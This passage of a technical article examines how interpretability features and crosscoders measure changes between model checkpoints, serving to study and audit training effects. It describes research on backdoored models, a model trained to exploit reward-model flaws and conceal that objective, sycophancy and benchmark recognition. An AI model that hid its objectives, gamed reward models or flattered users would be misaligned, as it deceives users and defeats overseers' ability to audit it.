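| False firings | 198 | 297 | 195 |
| All firings | 268 | 367 | 367 |
| Precision | 26% | 19% | 47% |
| Recall | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The firing rate is the same in both cases, but precision differs greatly. If judges read 100 firings from the later checkpoint, about 19 should match the label in one case and 47 in the other. Measuring the false-alarm rate directly takes much more reading. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, researchers would need about 3,800 passages without the concept from each checkpoint.

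Precision and recall together also give an estimate of how common the concept is:

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{firing rate} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For the later checkpoint, this gives 1% in the first case and about 2.5% in the second. The calculation needs precision and recall measured on the later checkpoint. Reusing the earlier checkpoint's precision of 26% gives about 1.4%, which is wrong in both cases.

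Precision depends on how common the concept is, so it can change while the measurement stays sound, as in the second case. Invariance fails if recall or the false-alarm rate changes. Higher recall could not explain this rise, since even perfect recall would bring the firing rate only to 2.98%.

### Where the dictionary comes from

Researchers have to choose which model's activations to train the dictionary on, and each choice makes some kinds of change harder to measure.

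| Dictionary | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| From the base model | Often public and already labelled | May lack features for what training adds, and may fit later checkpoints worse |
| From a snapshot midway through training | Closer to both checkpoints | Needs new labels, and may still fit one checkpoint better |
| One for each checkpoint | Fits each checkpoint well | Someone has to match the features, and many may have no match |
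| Crosscoder | Gives each feature a direction in both models | Can make shared features look new |

Anthropic used a midway snapshot for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Separate dictionaries are the hardest to use for a claim about one labelled feature, because even two dictionaries for the same model can share fewer than half their features.

If the same dictionary is used on both checkpoints, a change in a feature must come from the model, but it may not be a change in what the feature's label names. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which applied public SAEs to Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning on four tasks, makes the usual argument for a fixed dictionary, that any change in the features "reflects a genuine representational shift rather than adaptation of the SAE itself". Suppose a "deception" feature fires when the activation along its direction exceeds 2, and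 a mild lie produces 2.2. If fine-tuning rotates the model's own deception direction by 30 degrees, the same lie produces only $2.2 \times \cos 30° = 1.9$ along the old direction. The feature no longer fires, although the model represents the lie as strongly as before.

Changes unrelated to any one concept can also shift many feature readings at once. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied public SAEs to models pruned by setting some of their weights to zero. Removing the smallest half of the weights in Gemma 3 1B lowered the share of activation variance that the original SAE explained only from 99% to 92%, but it cut the average number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5. Someone tracking a single "deception" feature might well have reported a large fall in deception. Another pruning method that removed the same share of weights reduced the number of active features only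 to 11.0. Pruning isn't post-training, but this example is a good reason to report sparsity as well as reconstruction error, as Anthropic did.

### When a dictionary ages

Even when both of those checks look good, individual features may have become less useful. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tracked dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B through five rounds of training. In each round, the model trained on about 5 million tokens of text, all generated by its predecessor. A control copy of each model trained on the same amount of real text.

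With each round, the original dictionary fitted the self-trained Pythia model worse than it fitted the control. In Gemma, the fit worsened a little at an early layer and a lot at a late one. Gupte and colleagues then trained the old dictionaries further on the new activations, which restored most of the reconstruction quality.

In Pythia, adapting the dictionary did not restore the features. The test used 35 classification tasks, such as recognising a person's profession or a programming language. A classifier that could use only the best single feature still did worse than in the control, while one that could use every feature did about as well. The information was still in the dictionary, but it was spread across more features. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind once the dictionary had adapted.

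A simplified example shows how reconstruction can recover without the features. Suppose one feature reads deception, $s$, and another reads the length of the response, $t$. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees within the plane they span. The new readings are

$$\frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{t-s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new pair reconstructs every activation exactly as well as the old one, and a classifier that sees both readings can still recover $s$. But the first feature now rises whenever responses get longer. If it has kept its old label, longer answers will look like more deception. (A real SAE cannot have negative strengths, so it could not rotate quite this freely.)

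Low reconstruction error means that the dictionary as a whole still describes the activations, but the labels could be out of date. Another common check is to put the reconstruction back into the model and see how well the model still predicts the next token. This check has a similar weakness, since Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with some parts frozen at random values did as well on it as fully trained ones. Validating a labelled feature at a new checkpoint requires measuring its precision and recall there.

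The Pythia result comes from a single training run of a small model, and developers don't use self-consuming training in post-training. Gupte and colleagues cite earlier findings that SAEs often transfer from base to chat models, so ageing may be mild in many practical cases. But they report only how much the damage exceeds that in the control, which leaves out any ageing that ordinary training causes.

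Another approach uses readings that depend less on the exact directions. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) does this for probes. A relative representation describes an activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on a set of reference texts. If training rotated the whole space, these similarities would stay the same. Probes built on these similarities kept working better than standard ones after model updates. When moved to a different model, they kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance, on average. That is a good result for monitoring, but a loss of up to 15% could still produce a spurious difference between two checkpoints.

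### How crosscoders sort features

A crosscoder avoids the need to match features by learning one dictionary for both models. It reads both models' activations on the same token and computes a single strength $f_j$ for each feature. It then multiplies that strength by a different direction for each model:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{c}^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{c}^{\text{chat}}$$

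Because the two models share the strength, a crosscoder doesn't directly show that a feature fires more in one of them. Researchers look at the lengths of the directions instead:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A score of 1 means the feature contributes nothing to the base model's reconstruction, and 0.5 means its two directions are equally long. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a feature "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9, "shared" if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" if it scores at most 0.1. The cut-offs are a matter of judgment. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compared models with different architectures,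 found no clear separation into three groups and counted features scoring from 0.3 to 0.7 as shared.

A "chat-only" feature was not necessarily introduced by chat training. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the original type of crosscoder can give a score of 1 to a concept that the base model also represents. Both come from the crosscoder's L1 sparsity penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by the combined length of its two directions.

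Complete shrinkage happens when the penalty removes a direction that the base model uses. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the crosscoder minimises squared error plus the length of each direction. The best length for a concept of size $c$ is $c - 0.5$, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction therefore gets a length of 0.5 and the base direction gets zero. The score is 1, although the true sizes would give 0.8.

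In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only one. At a penalty strength of 10, a shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $10 \times (1 + 1) = 20$. Two separate features, each with a direction of length 1 in one model and zero in the other, have penalties of 10 each. The totals are equal, so training doesn't favour the shared version. Someone who saw only the chat-only feature would think the concept was new. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions were nearly identical.

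### Detecting false chat-only features

Minder and colleagues' test, Latent Scaling, measures whether an apparently chat-only feature also helps to explain the base model's activations. It finds the multiple $\beta$ of the feature's chat direction that best fits each model's activations:

$$\beta_j^M = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \left\|\mathbf{h}_t^M - \beta f_{jt}\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\right\|^2 \qquad\qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

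Here $M$ is either the base or the chat model, $\mathbf{h}_t^M$ is its activation at token $t$, and $f_{jt}$ is the feature's strength at that token. A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is about equally present in both models. Computing the ratio on the crosscoder's errors detects shrinkage, because the errors contain what the missing direction should have explained. Computing it on the reconstructions detects decoupling, because the reconstructions include the concept as explained by other features.

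The remedy is to enforce sparsity differently, using BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most useful features in each batch of text and switches off the rest. It puts no direct penalty on the length of a direction. It also discourages splitting, because two active features use up more of the fixed number than one does.

The table shows how many apparently new features were false, which here means that the ratio was above 0.6.

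| Models compared | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67%) | 1 of 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (50%) | 13 of 97 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 235 of 246 (96%) | None reported as new |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 58 of 59 (98%) | None reported as new |

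In the last two rows, which come closest to comparing checkpoints of one model, almost every "new" feature from the L1 crosscoder was false. Training may still have changed the model even when BatchTopK finds no new features. After the medical training, 13 of the highest-scoring BatchTopK features had ratios below 0.2, but none of them scored 0.9.

The BatchTopK scores also predicted the features' effects on behaviour better than the L1 scores did. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the resulting predictions were to the chat model's. Over the start of each response, adding the higher-scoring half of the selected features closed 50% of the gap, while adding the lower-scoring half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half.

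Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the BatchTopK crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part it did reconstruct. Like other dictionary methods, it also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses differently. The experiments cover only the middle layers of fairly small models.

### Dedicated Feature and Delta crosscoders

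BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, takes priority over one that reduces it by 1.0 in only one model. If training makes a small, specific change, the crosscoder may never learn a feature for it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, avoid this by reserving some features for each model. In their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, a reserved feature has a direction in one model and exactly zero in the other. In simulations with known concepts, this design recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually also produced more false positives. They consider this worthwhile for safety auditing, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

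The method is less suitable for someone who wants to cite the result as evidence, because the researcher decides in advance how many features are exclusive. Even two identical models would have thousands of them. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of their exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen. They also stress that "exclusive" describes a representation, not a concept. When they compared Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, they found a Qwen-exclusive feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but Llama may know just as much about the subject. They designed the method for models with different architectures, and in early experiments it worked poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

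For that comparison, it may be better to model the change directly. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that crosscoders may be a poor way to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off), because they reconstruct both models and capture the difference between them only indirectly. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) add the difference to the training objective. Their crosscoder also has to predict $\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the activations before and after fine-tuning, using only the features outside a reserved shared set.

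They tested it on ten models that researchers had given a narrow new behaviour, such as believing a false fact about baking or hiding a secret word. In all ten, at least one of the three top-ranked features affected the behaviour when steered. An older method with reserved shared features succeeded on six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures). The researchers knew what each model had learned, which probably made the right feature easier to recognise than in a real audit.

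As a control that other studies could copy, Kassem and colleagues also trained the crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale where 0.5 means shared, every feature outside the shared set scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This is good evidence that the method doesn't produce false differences between identical models, but it doesn't show how often the method would flag an unimportant difference between two models that do differ.

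### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The artefacts matter for broader claims about the effects of different kinds of training. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same base model on 47,000 mathematics problems. They used supervised fine-tuning to train one copy to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and reinforcement learning to reward the other for correct final answers. They repeated this with other base models.

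Crosscoders identified many features that seemed specific to the fine-tuned copy and only a few that seemed specific to the reinforcement-learning copy. The 50 most specific features stayed much the same during supervised fine-tuning, while those in reinforcement learning kept changing until late in training. Shi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning quickly adds specialised features, whereas reinforcement learning makes smaller, more gradual changes that preserve most of what the base model had.

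The conclusion may be right, but these features are weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues used crosscoders with an L1 penalty and did not apply Latent Scaling. In Minder and colleagues' tests, between half and nearly all of the apparently new features from such crosscoders were false. The contrast could survive if false features were equally common under both kinds of training, but nobody has checked whether they were.

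The stability result has a further problem. Shi and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they note that the same feature number can mean different things in separately trained crosscoders. The high overlap for supervised fine-tuning suggests that the numbering carried over to some extent. But when few features stand out, as in reinforcement learning, tiny differences in score determine which 50 rank highest, so the list could change a great deal even if the model hardly changed. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once removes the numbering problem. It also had more features specific to supervised fine-tuning, though it used the same kind of penalty.

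The choice of text may have favoured the same result. Half of the crosscoders' training text was reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The supervised copy had learned to imitate similar worked solutions, so this text was well suited to showing how it had changed. The reinforcement-learning copy might have looked more distinctive on its own answers.

### The same text or each model's own answers

A comparison can run both checkpoints on the same text, or run each on its own answers. If the concept is a property of the text, such as a mention of fraud, using the same text keeps its prevalence fixed, so any rise in the feature's activity must come from how the checkpoints process the text. If each checkpoint runs on its own answers, a rise may mean only that the later checkpoint writes differently.

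To separate the two effects, researchers can have both checkpoints read both sets of answers. Kassem and colleagues do this when they prepare their training data. They have each model answer 100,000 prompts, then run every answer through both models. Suppose the results for a "deception" feature, in firings per 100 responses, are as follows:

| | Answers by the earlier checkpoint | Answers by the later checkpoint |
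|---|---|---|
| Read by the earlier checkpoint | 2 | 5 |
| Read by the later checkpoint | 3 | 6 |

If each checkpoint reads only its own answers, firings rise from 2 to 6. But the feature fires 3 times when the later checkpoint reads the earlier answers, so only 1 of the 4 extra firings comes from a change in how the model reads. The other 3 come from the new answers, and the earlier checkpoint responds to those in the same way. In real data the two effects may not simply add, and the split can depend on which checkpoint reads both sets of answers.

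A rise that comes from the writing isn't an error, since a developer wants to know whether the later model writes more deceptive answers. But in that case the feature adds little unless it finds deceptive answers that human readers miss.

Shared text has a limitation when the claim is about the model's own intentions. A checkpoint that reads another model's lie is not lying, so a feature for the model's own deception should perhaps stay inactive, and a comparison on shared text could miss a real increase. It would be better to let each checkpoint write its own answers, have people sort them into deceptive and honest ones, and compare the feature's recall on the deceptive answers and its false alarms on the honest ones. This tests the feature on the model's own deception without assuming that both checkpoints deceive equally often.

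### The chat template

Even identical text can be common in one model's training data and rare in the other's. Chat models receive conversations in a template, with special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. The base model's pretraining data may contain few or none of these tokens, so its activations on them can differ from the chat model's for reasons unrelated to honesty or harm.

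Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only features in their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma fired mainly on template tokens. In an independent crosscoder trained on the same two models without the template, only 1.6% of features were classed as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the group's own L1 crosscoder. They suggest the missing template may partly explain the difference, though the other crosscoder was also much smaller. Some template tokens have unusual representations in the Llama models, so they replaced those tokens with ordinary characters.

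Discarding everything that happens on the template tokens would be a mistake, because chat models do important computation there. When Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's activations with the base model's everywhere except on these tokens, its predictions came at least as close to normal as when they added the most chat-specific half of the features. Some features that respond to harmful requests also fire on the template tokens after the request, so an average that leaves these tokens out could miss a real change in refusal.

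It is best to report results for template tokens and ordinary text separately, and to run the base model both with and without the template. If a "harmful request" feature seems new only when the template is present, the base model may have the concept but not respond to it in an unfamiliar format. Comparing two post-training checkpoints reduces this problem because both have seen the template, but the formatting features in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 comparison suggest that some of it may remain.

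## Deciding whether training caused the difference

If a feature has the same meaning at both checkpoints and fires more at the later one, the checkpoints differ, but the training method may not be the reason. A second run of the same method might not produce the difference. The feature might stand out only because someone searched through thousands of features, or the base model might already have had the property.

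### Running the same training again

Two runs of the same training recipe produce different models because the order of the examples, the starting values of any new weights and rounding errors vary between runs. Comparing one base model with one trained model therefore can't separate the effect of the recipe from random variation in that run.

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how large those accidents are. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to call software functions. They used supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and a light form of reinforcement learning, and repeated each method several times.

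To compare two checkpoints, they recorded which features fire together. They ran each checkpoint on 500 passages of general text and used SAEs trained on the base model to read layers 14 and 22. The link between feature $i$ in layer 14 and feature $j$ in layer 22 has a weight equal to the average product of their strengths $z$ at the end of each passage $x$:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_x z_i(x)\,z_j(x)$$

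(The sum includes only the 2,000 largest products from each passage.) The 10,000 heaviest links form the checkpoint's co-activation graph. The distance between graphs $A$ and $B$ is

$$D = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two graphs share 9,700 of their 10,000 links, there are 10,300 different links in all, and the distance is about 0.058.

A recipe's rerun band is the range of distances between its reruns. A run is outside the band if it is farther from the base model than any two reruns are from each other.

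| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base model | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Preference optimisation, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Preference optimisation, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Preference optimisation, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
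| Light reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

Supervised fine-tuning had a clear effect, and a repeat on Llama 3.1 8B gave the same result. Even so, two fine-tuned runs were more than half as far from each other as either was from the base model. However long preference optimisation lasted, the distance from the base model was at the edge of the range of variation between runs. If only a single run had been compared with the base model, the distance of about 0.033 would have looked like an effect of preference optimisation, but two preference-optimised runs differ by about as much.

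The reinforcement-learning runs were all inside their band, but this doesn't mean the training did nothing. Accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems rose from 53% to about 89%. The graphs came from general text, which may not activate what the model had learned. The band was also unusually wide because it mixed runs of different lengths and included one run with a different reward.

A band can hide an effect that every run shares. Suppose, as a simplification, that every run moves the model 3 units in one common direction and 3 units in a random direction of its own, with all these directions at right angles. Each run then ends up $\sqrt{3^2+3^2} \approx 4.2$ units from the base model and from every other run. The common effect is as large as the random one, but no run is outside the band.

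Hardware can add to the noise. In an earlier version of the analysis, the number of preference-optimisation runs outside the band rose with the length of training, from none at 12 steps to two at 29 and four at 60. Chen and colleagues then found they had built the base model's graph on one type of graphics processor and the trained models' graphs on others. Rebuilding the base graph on a different type moved it by 0.037, about as far as a rerun would. The pattern disappeared when they built every graph on the same type, and they withdrew the claim. Anyone who compares activations recorded months apart should first rule out a difference in hardware.

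### How many reruns are enough

Suppose that training changes the graph no more than a rerun does, so that the base model is in effect one more run. With $k$ runs, there are then $k+1$ checkpoints, each equally likely to be the odd one out, and only one can be the odd one out at a time. The probability that all $k$ runs are outside the band is therefore at most

$$p \le \frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four runs, the bound on $p$ is 0.2, no matter how far the base model is from them. Lowering it to the conventional 0.05 takes 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later ran supervised fine-tuning 20 times, and all 20 runs were outside the band, so $p \le 1/21$, or about 0.048. The 190 distances between these runs don't lower the bound further, because they all come from the same 20 runs.

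The bound assumes that the base model is like another run, which is somewhat artificial because every run starts from the base model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on the size of the effect and its repetition on a second model.

Showing that two recipes differ takes fewer runs. Eight runs can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. If the recipes made no difference, the chance that one group's distances would all exceed the other's would be at most 2 in 70, or about 0.029. At 29 steps, the distances for supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation did not overlap. But the recipes also used different data, and the learning rate (the size of each training update) was ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

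Chen and colleagues measured whole graphs, so applying their method to one labelled feature goes beyond what they tested. A single feature could be much noisier than a graph, especially if it fires rarely. A reproducible change in the graph also doesn't support any particular label. The effect of supervised fine-tuning was about as clear when they replaced the SAEs with random directions. Most of the link weight that fine-tuning specifically removed had led to one feature for numbers, whitespace and markup, and few people would report that loss as a change in the model's values.

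One advantage of a single feature is that its change has a direction as well as a size. Suppose a "deception" feature fires in 2 of every 100 responses before post-training, and in 6, 3, 8, 5 and 4 of every 100 after five separate runs of the same recipe. The average rise is 3.2, with a standard error of 0.86. If the rises are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 5.6. The recipe seems to raise the feature's firing rate, but the first run alone would not have shown how uncertain the size of the rise is.

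Anthropic's comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used two checkpoints from one training run. Repeating the post-training of a model that size would be very expensive, and measuring the variation between runs on a small model or with a different recipe is a poor substitute. Such a result therefore supports only the claim that the feature's activation rose in this run.

### Checking the base model

In a matched-base control, researchers measure both the trained model and the checkpoint from just before the training in question, using the same dictionary and text, and attribute only the change to training. Some researchers instead examine only the trained model and attribute whatever they find to training.

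In an example from Chen and colleagues, the top 1% of active features in layer 22 received 42.7% of the graph's total weight in the base model and 42.9% after reinforcement learning, so training barely changed the concentration. Shuffling the trained model's weights among the links gave only about 33%. This shows that the concentration was far greater than chance would produce, but without the base model's figure, it could have been wrongly attributed to reinforcement learning.

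A feature labeled "deception" may be strong in a chat model entirely because of pretraining, since the internet contains plenty of text about deception. Attributing the feature to post-training as a whole therefore requires a comparison with the pretrained model, or with the checkpoint from just before the reinforcement-learning stage if the claim is only about that stage.

### Choosing features from a ranked list

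Ranking features by how much they rose produces a top ten even if training had no effect. If a million features changed only by normally distributed random noise, the ten largest rises would all be more than four standard deviations above the average. Each of these rises would look remarkable to someone who didn't know how many features there were.

Some of ten randomly picked features will probably have interesting labels. If 3% of features have labels a reader would find alarming, ten random picks will include at least one of them $1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$ of the time. Across six independent lists of ten, at least one alarming label will appear $1 - 0.97^{60} \approx 84\%$ of the time. Anthropic published six lists of ten for Sonnet 4.5.

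The real share of alarming labels may be much higher on safety tests, because many of the features active in a scenario about blackmail or fraud will have labels about crime, secrecy or manipulation. If the share were 15%, a list of ten features would include at least one alarming label about 80% of the time. To estimate this baseline, researchers can repeatedly draw ten random features that fire about as often on the same text as those in the real list. They can then mix these lists with the real one and have people who don't know which is which count the alarming labels.

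A defender of the Sonnet 4.5 analysis could reply that one feature, "fake or suspicious content", was in the top ten for all four misalignment tests but not for ordinary chat questions. This is much stronger evidence than an appearance in one list. If the four lists were independent random draws from 1,000 candidates, the chance of at least one feature appearing in all four would be about 1 in 100,000.

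But the lists are not independent, because the tests share much of their content and formatting. Even the feature for colons in JSON appears in three of the four. Recurrence shows that a feature rose on this kind of text, but the cause could be anything the tests have in common. All four lists also compare the same two checkpoints, so recurrence can't rule out an accident of that training run.

Selecting the features that changed most also exaggerates the size of their changes, because a feature is more likely to be selected when noise inflates its measured change. Choosing features on one half of the prompts and reporting their changes on the other half corrects for this.

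### A feature for the wrong kind of keys

Ranked lists of features can still have problems after statistical correction for the number of features. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) looked for features that fire when GPT-2 small incorrectly completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model succeeded on 239 of 300 prompts.

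Of 24,576 features, 146 differed significantly between failures and successes after a strict correction for the number of tests. The top feature, whose label was about cryptographic keys, was about 56 times stronger on failures. In 45 of the 300 prompts, John hands over "the keys" instead of a drink. The model failed on 42 of those prompts but on only 19 of the other 255. The feature was responding to the word "keys", and without those prompts, only 5 features differed significantly.

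The correction worked as intended, since the feature's association with failure was not due to chance. But it can't detect that one word explains most of the list, or show that the feature causes the failures. Switching the feature off did not help the model.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then generated new prompts with other random seeds. Across five sets of prompts, the model always failed on at least 75% of the sentences about keys, but this feature ranked first in only one set. The change in ranking was small, because the features that replaced it had ranked second, third and fifth in the original list, with nearly the same effect size. The underlying finding was stable, but someone who reported only the top label would have named it differently depending on the seed.

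### Forty-three concealment features

An independent researcher used ranked features to study concealment in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to misbehave. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the reward models that score AI answers, and to hide doing so. The data were 3,573 prompts, each with one response that conceals this objective and one that reveals it.

The researcher ran each response through the model without its prompt, averaged the activations over the tokens and computed the strengths of 65,536 SAE features. With that many tests, the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce over 3,000 false positives if every feature could fire. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. The researcher reported that 43 features passed, but one of the five printed as examples has a p-value of $4.5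 \times 10^{-6}$, which is above the threshold, so the count may be slightly off.

These features distinguish two kinds of text. The model was reading responses from a dataset, not deciding whether to conceal anything. One feature fired on openings such as "That's an excellent question", and another on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". The researcher named them after deflection but did not claim that they cause it.

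The researcher then ran the same responses through the original Llama model as a matched-base control. A second analysis added two intermediate checkpoints. The table combines the results for four features and shows how much stronger each was on concealing responses than on confessing ones.

| Feature | Original model | After reading about the flaws | After training to exploit them | After training to resist questioning |
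|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | About 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 6725, stock self-description | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 53054, appreciative deflection | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Half of the final gap for appreciative deflection was already present in the base model, before any of this training, and the gap for feature 57634 was larger in the base model than in the final one. Only the first two features look mainly like products of training.

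The researcher concluded that the deflection features emerged only after the last training stage, in which the model learned to resist questioning about its objective. This conclusion fits the stock self-description feature better than the appreciative deflection feature, whose gap existed in the original model, disappeared and then returned.

The researcher's choice of features also biases the results towards this conclusion. All four came from an analysis of the final model, so a feature that separated the two kinds of response only at an earlier stage could not have been included. The response pairs also appear to be the training data for the last stage, with the concealing response marked as preferred. The final model may therefore react differently to these texts because it has already been trained on them. Using new pairs would test this, and repeating each training stage several times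 would show whether the variation in the table is larger than the random variation between runs.

The difference disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of the response alone. Concealment may show up only in the response, or the extra tokens may have diluted the difference. The statistical test also made a difference harder to detect. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so a paired test would have cancelled much of the variation between prompts, but the researcher used a test for independent samples, which treats that variation as noise.

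### Changing the training data

The strongest evidence that training caused a difference comes from changing the training and seeing whether the difference changes with it. If developers suspect that certain examples made a model more deceptive, they can train it again without those examples and keep everything else the same.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predict what a model will learn from its training data. They used Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 response pairs in which one response is marked as preferred. They used an SAE to identify which features fired on each response, then grouped the features into 814 clusters and the response pairs into 512 topics. For each combination of cluster and topic, they calculated how much more often the features fired on the preferred responses than on the rejected ones, and compared this gap with the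 gap in the rest of the data. This comparison removes general effects, such as preferred responses being longer.

There are over 400,000 such combinations, so there is a serious risk of selecting some that stand out only by chance. Bhalla and colleagues split the data in half and kept only combinations whose effect had the same sign in both halves. Half of the combinations with no real effect would pass that test, but Bhalla and colleagues also ranked the combinations by the smaller of the two effects, so a large chance effect in one half is unlikely to put a combination at the top.

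They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the preferences and compared its responses before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed. A second method, which predicts how responses will change for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Its task was harder because a typical kind of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data.

These figures are good evidence that the preference data shaped what the model writes, but they provide little evidence about the labels, because the calculation would give the same result if the features were numbered instead of labelled. The better test of a label is whether it predicts behaviour. The analysis suggested that Dolci rewards some compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer harmful requests on standard tests. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the change may have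 been a general drop in refusals.

Bhalla and colleagues also rewrote about 5% of the training examples to show a trait such as overconfidence, formality or a habit of mentioning goblins, and the model picked up each trait. Experiments like this could fill a gap in Anthropic's search for deception features in Sonnet 4.5, where nobody knew how likely the method was to detect a real increase. A developer could add a known amount of deceptive behaviour to a test model's training data and see whether any "deception" feature rises.

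To prevent a model from learning a trait, they tried four methods:

- **Data filtering** removes the examples, or parts of examples, that show the trait.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a penalty for the trait from the reward. The new reward is $r' = r - \lambda s$, where $s$ measures the trait and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.
- **Steering during training** adds the trait's direction to the activations, so the model has less need to learn the trait itself.
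- **Inoculation prompting** asks for the trait in the training prompts and then drops the request when people use the model.

All four methods could reduce the planted traits, though filtering individual words worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence. For refusals, reward shaping worked most consistently across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Removing suspect examples from the training data is a better test of cause than reward shaping. If the model no longer shows a behaviour after the examples are removed, they probably caused it. Reward shaping adds a new pressure that could suppress a behaviour whatever its origin, so its success doesn't show what caused the behaviour.

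Training against one formatting habit, such as bold text, often reduced others, such as tables and emojis. Using SAE features as detectors caused fewer of these side effects than using other detectors, but also reduced the target habit less. If removing the examples behind one label changes several behaviours, the experiment can't show that the label names the right one.

The researchers also targeted four behaviours that appeared with particular kinds of prompt: flattering users about their physics theories, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising benchmark questions and inventing links to sensitive resources. Preference training had increased all four. The best method for each behaviour reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links.

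The fan fiction persisted after the researchers filtered it out of the preference data. They found many more similar examples in the data for the earlier supervised stage, and suggest that preference training amplified what the model had learned there. If a behavior persists after one stage's data is filtered, then, training data could still be the cause.

Reward shaping barely changed general sycophancy. The model was already highly sycophantic before preference training, which changed its sycophancy only slightly. Someone who tested only the final model could easily have blamed the preference data.

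### A controlled test for a labelled feature

For a claim such as "the honesty data reduced deception", a developer could run this experiment:

1. Write down which feature should fall, on what text and by how much.
2. Train one version of the model with the honesty data and another with neutral examples of similar length in its place, so that both versions get the same amount of training.
3. Train each version at least four times with different random seeds, and measure all the models on the same hardware.
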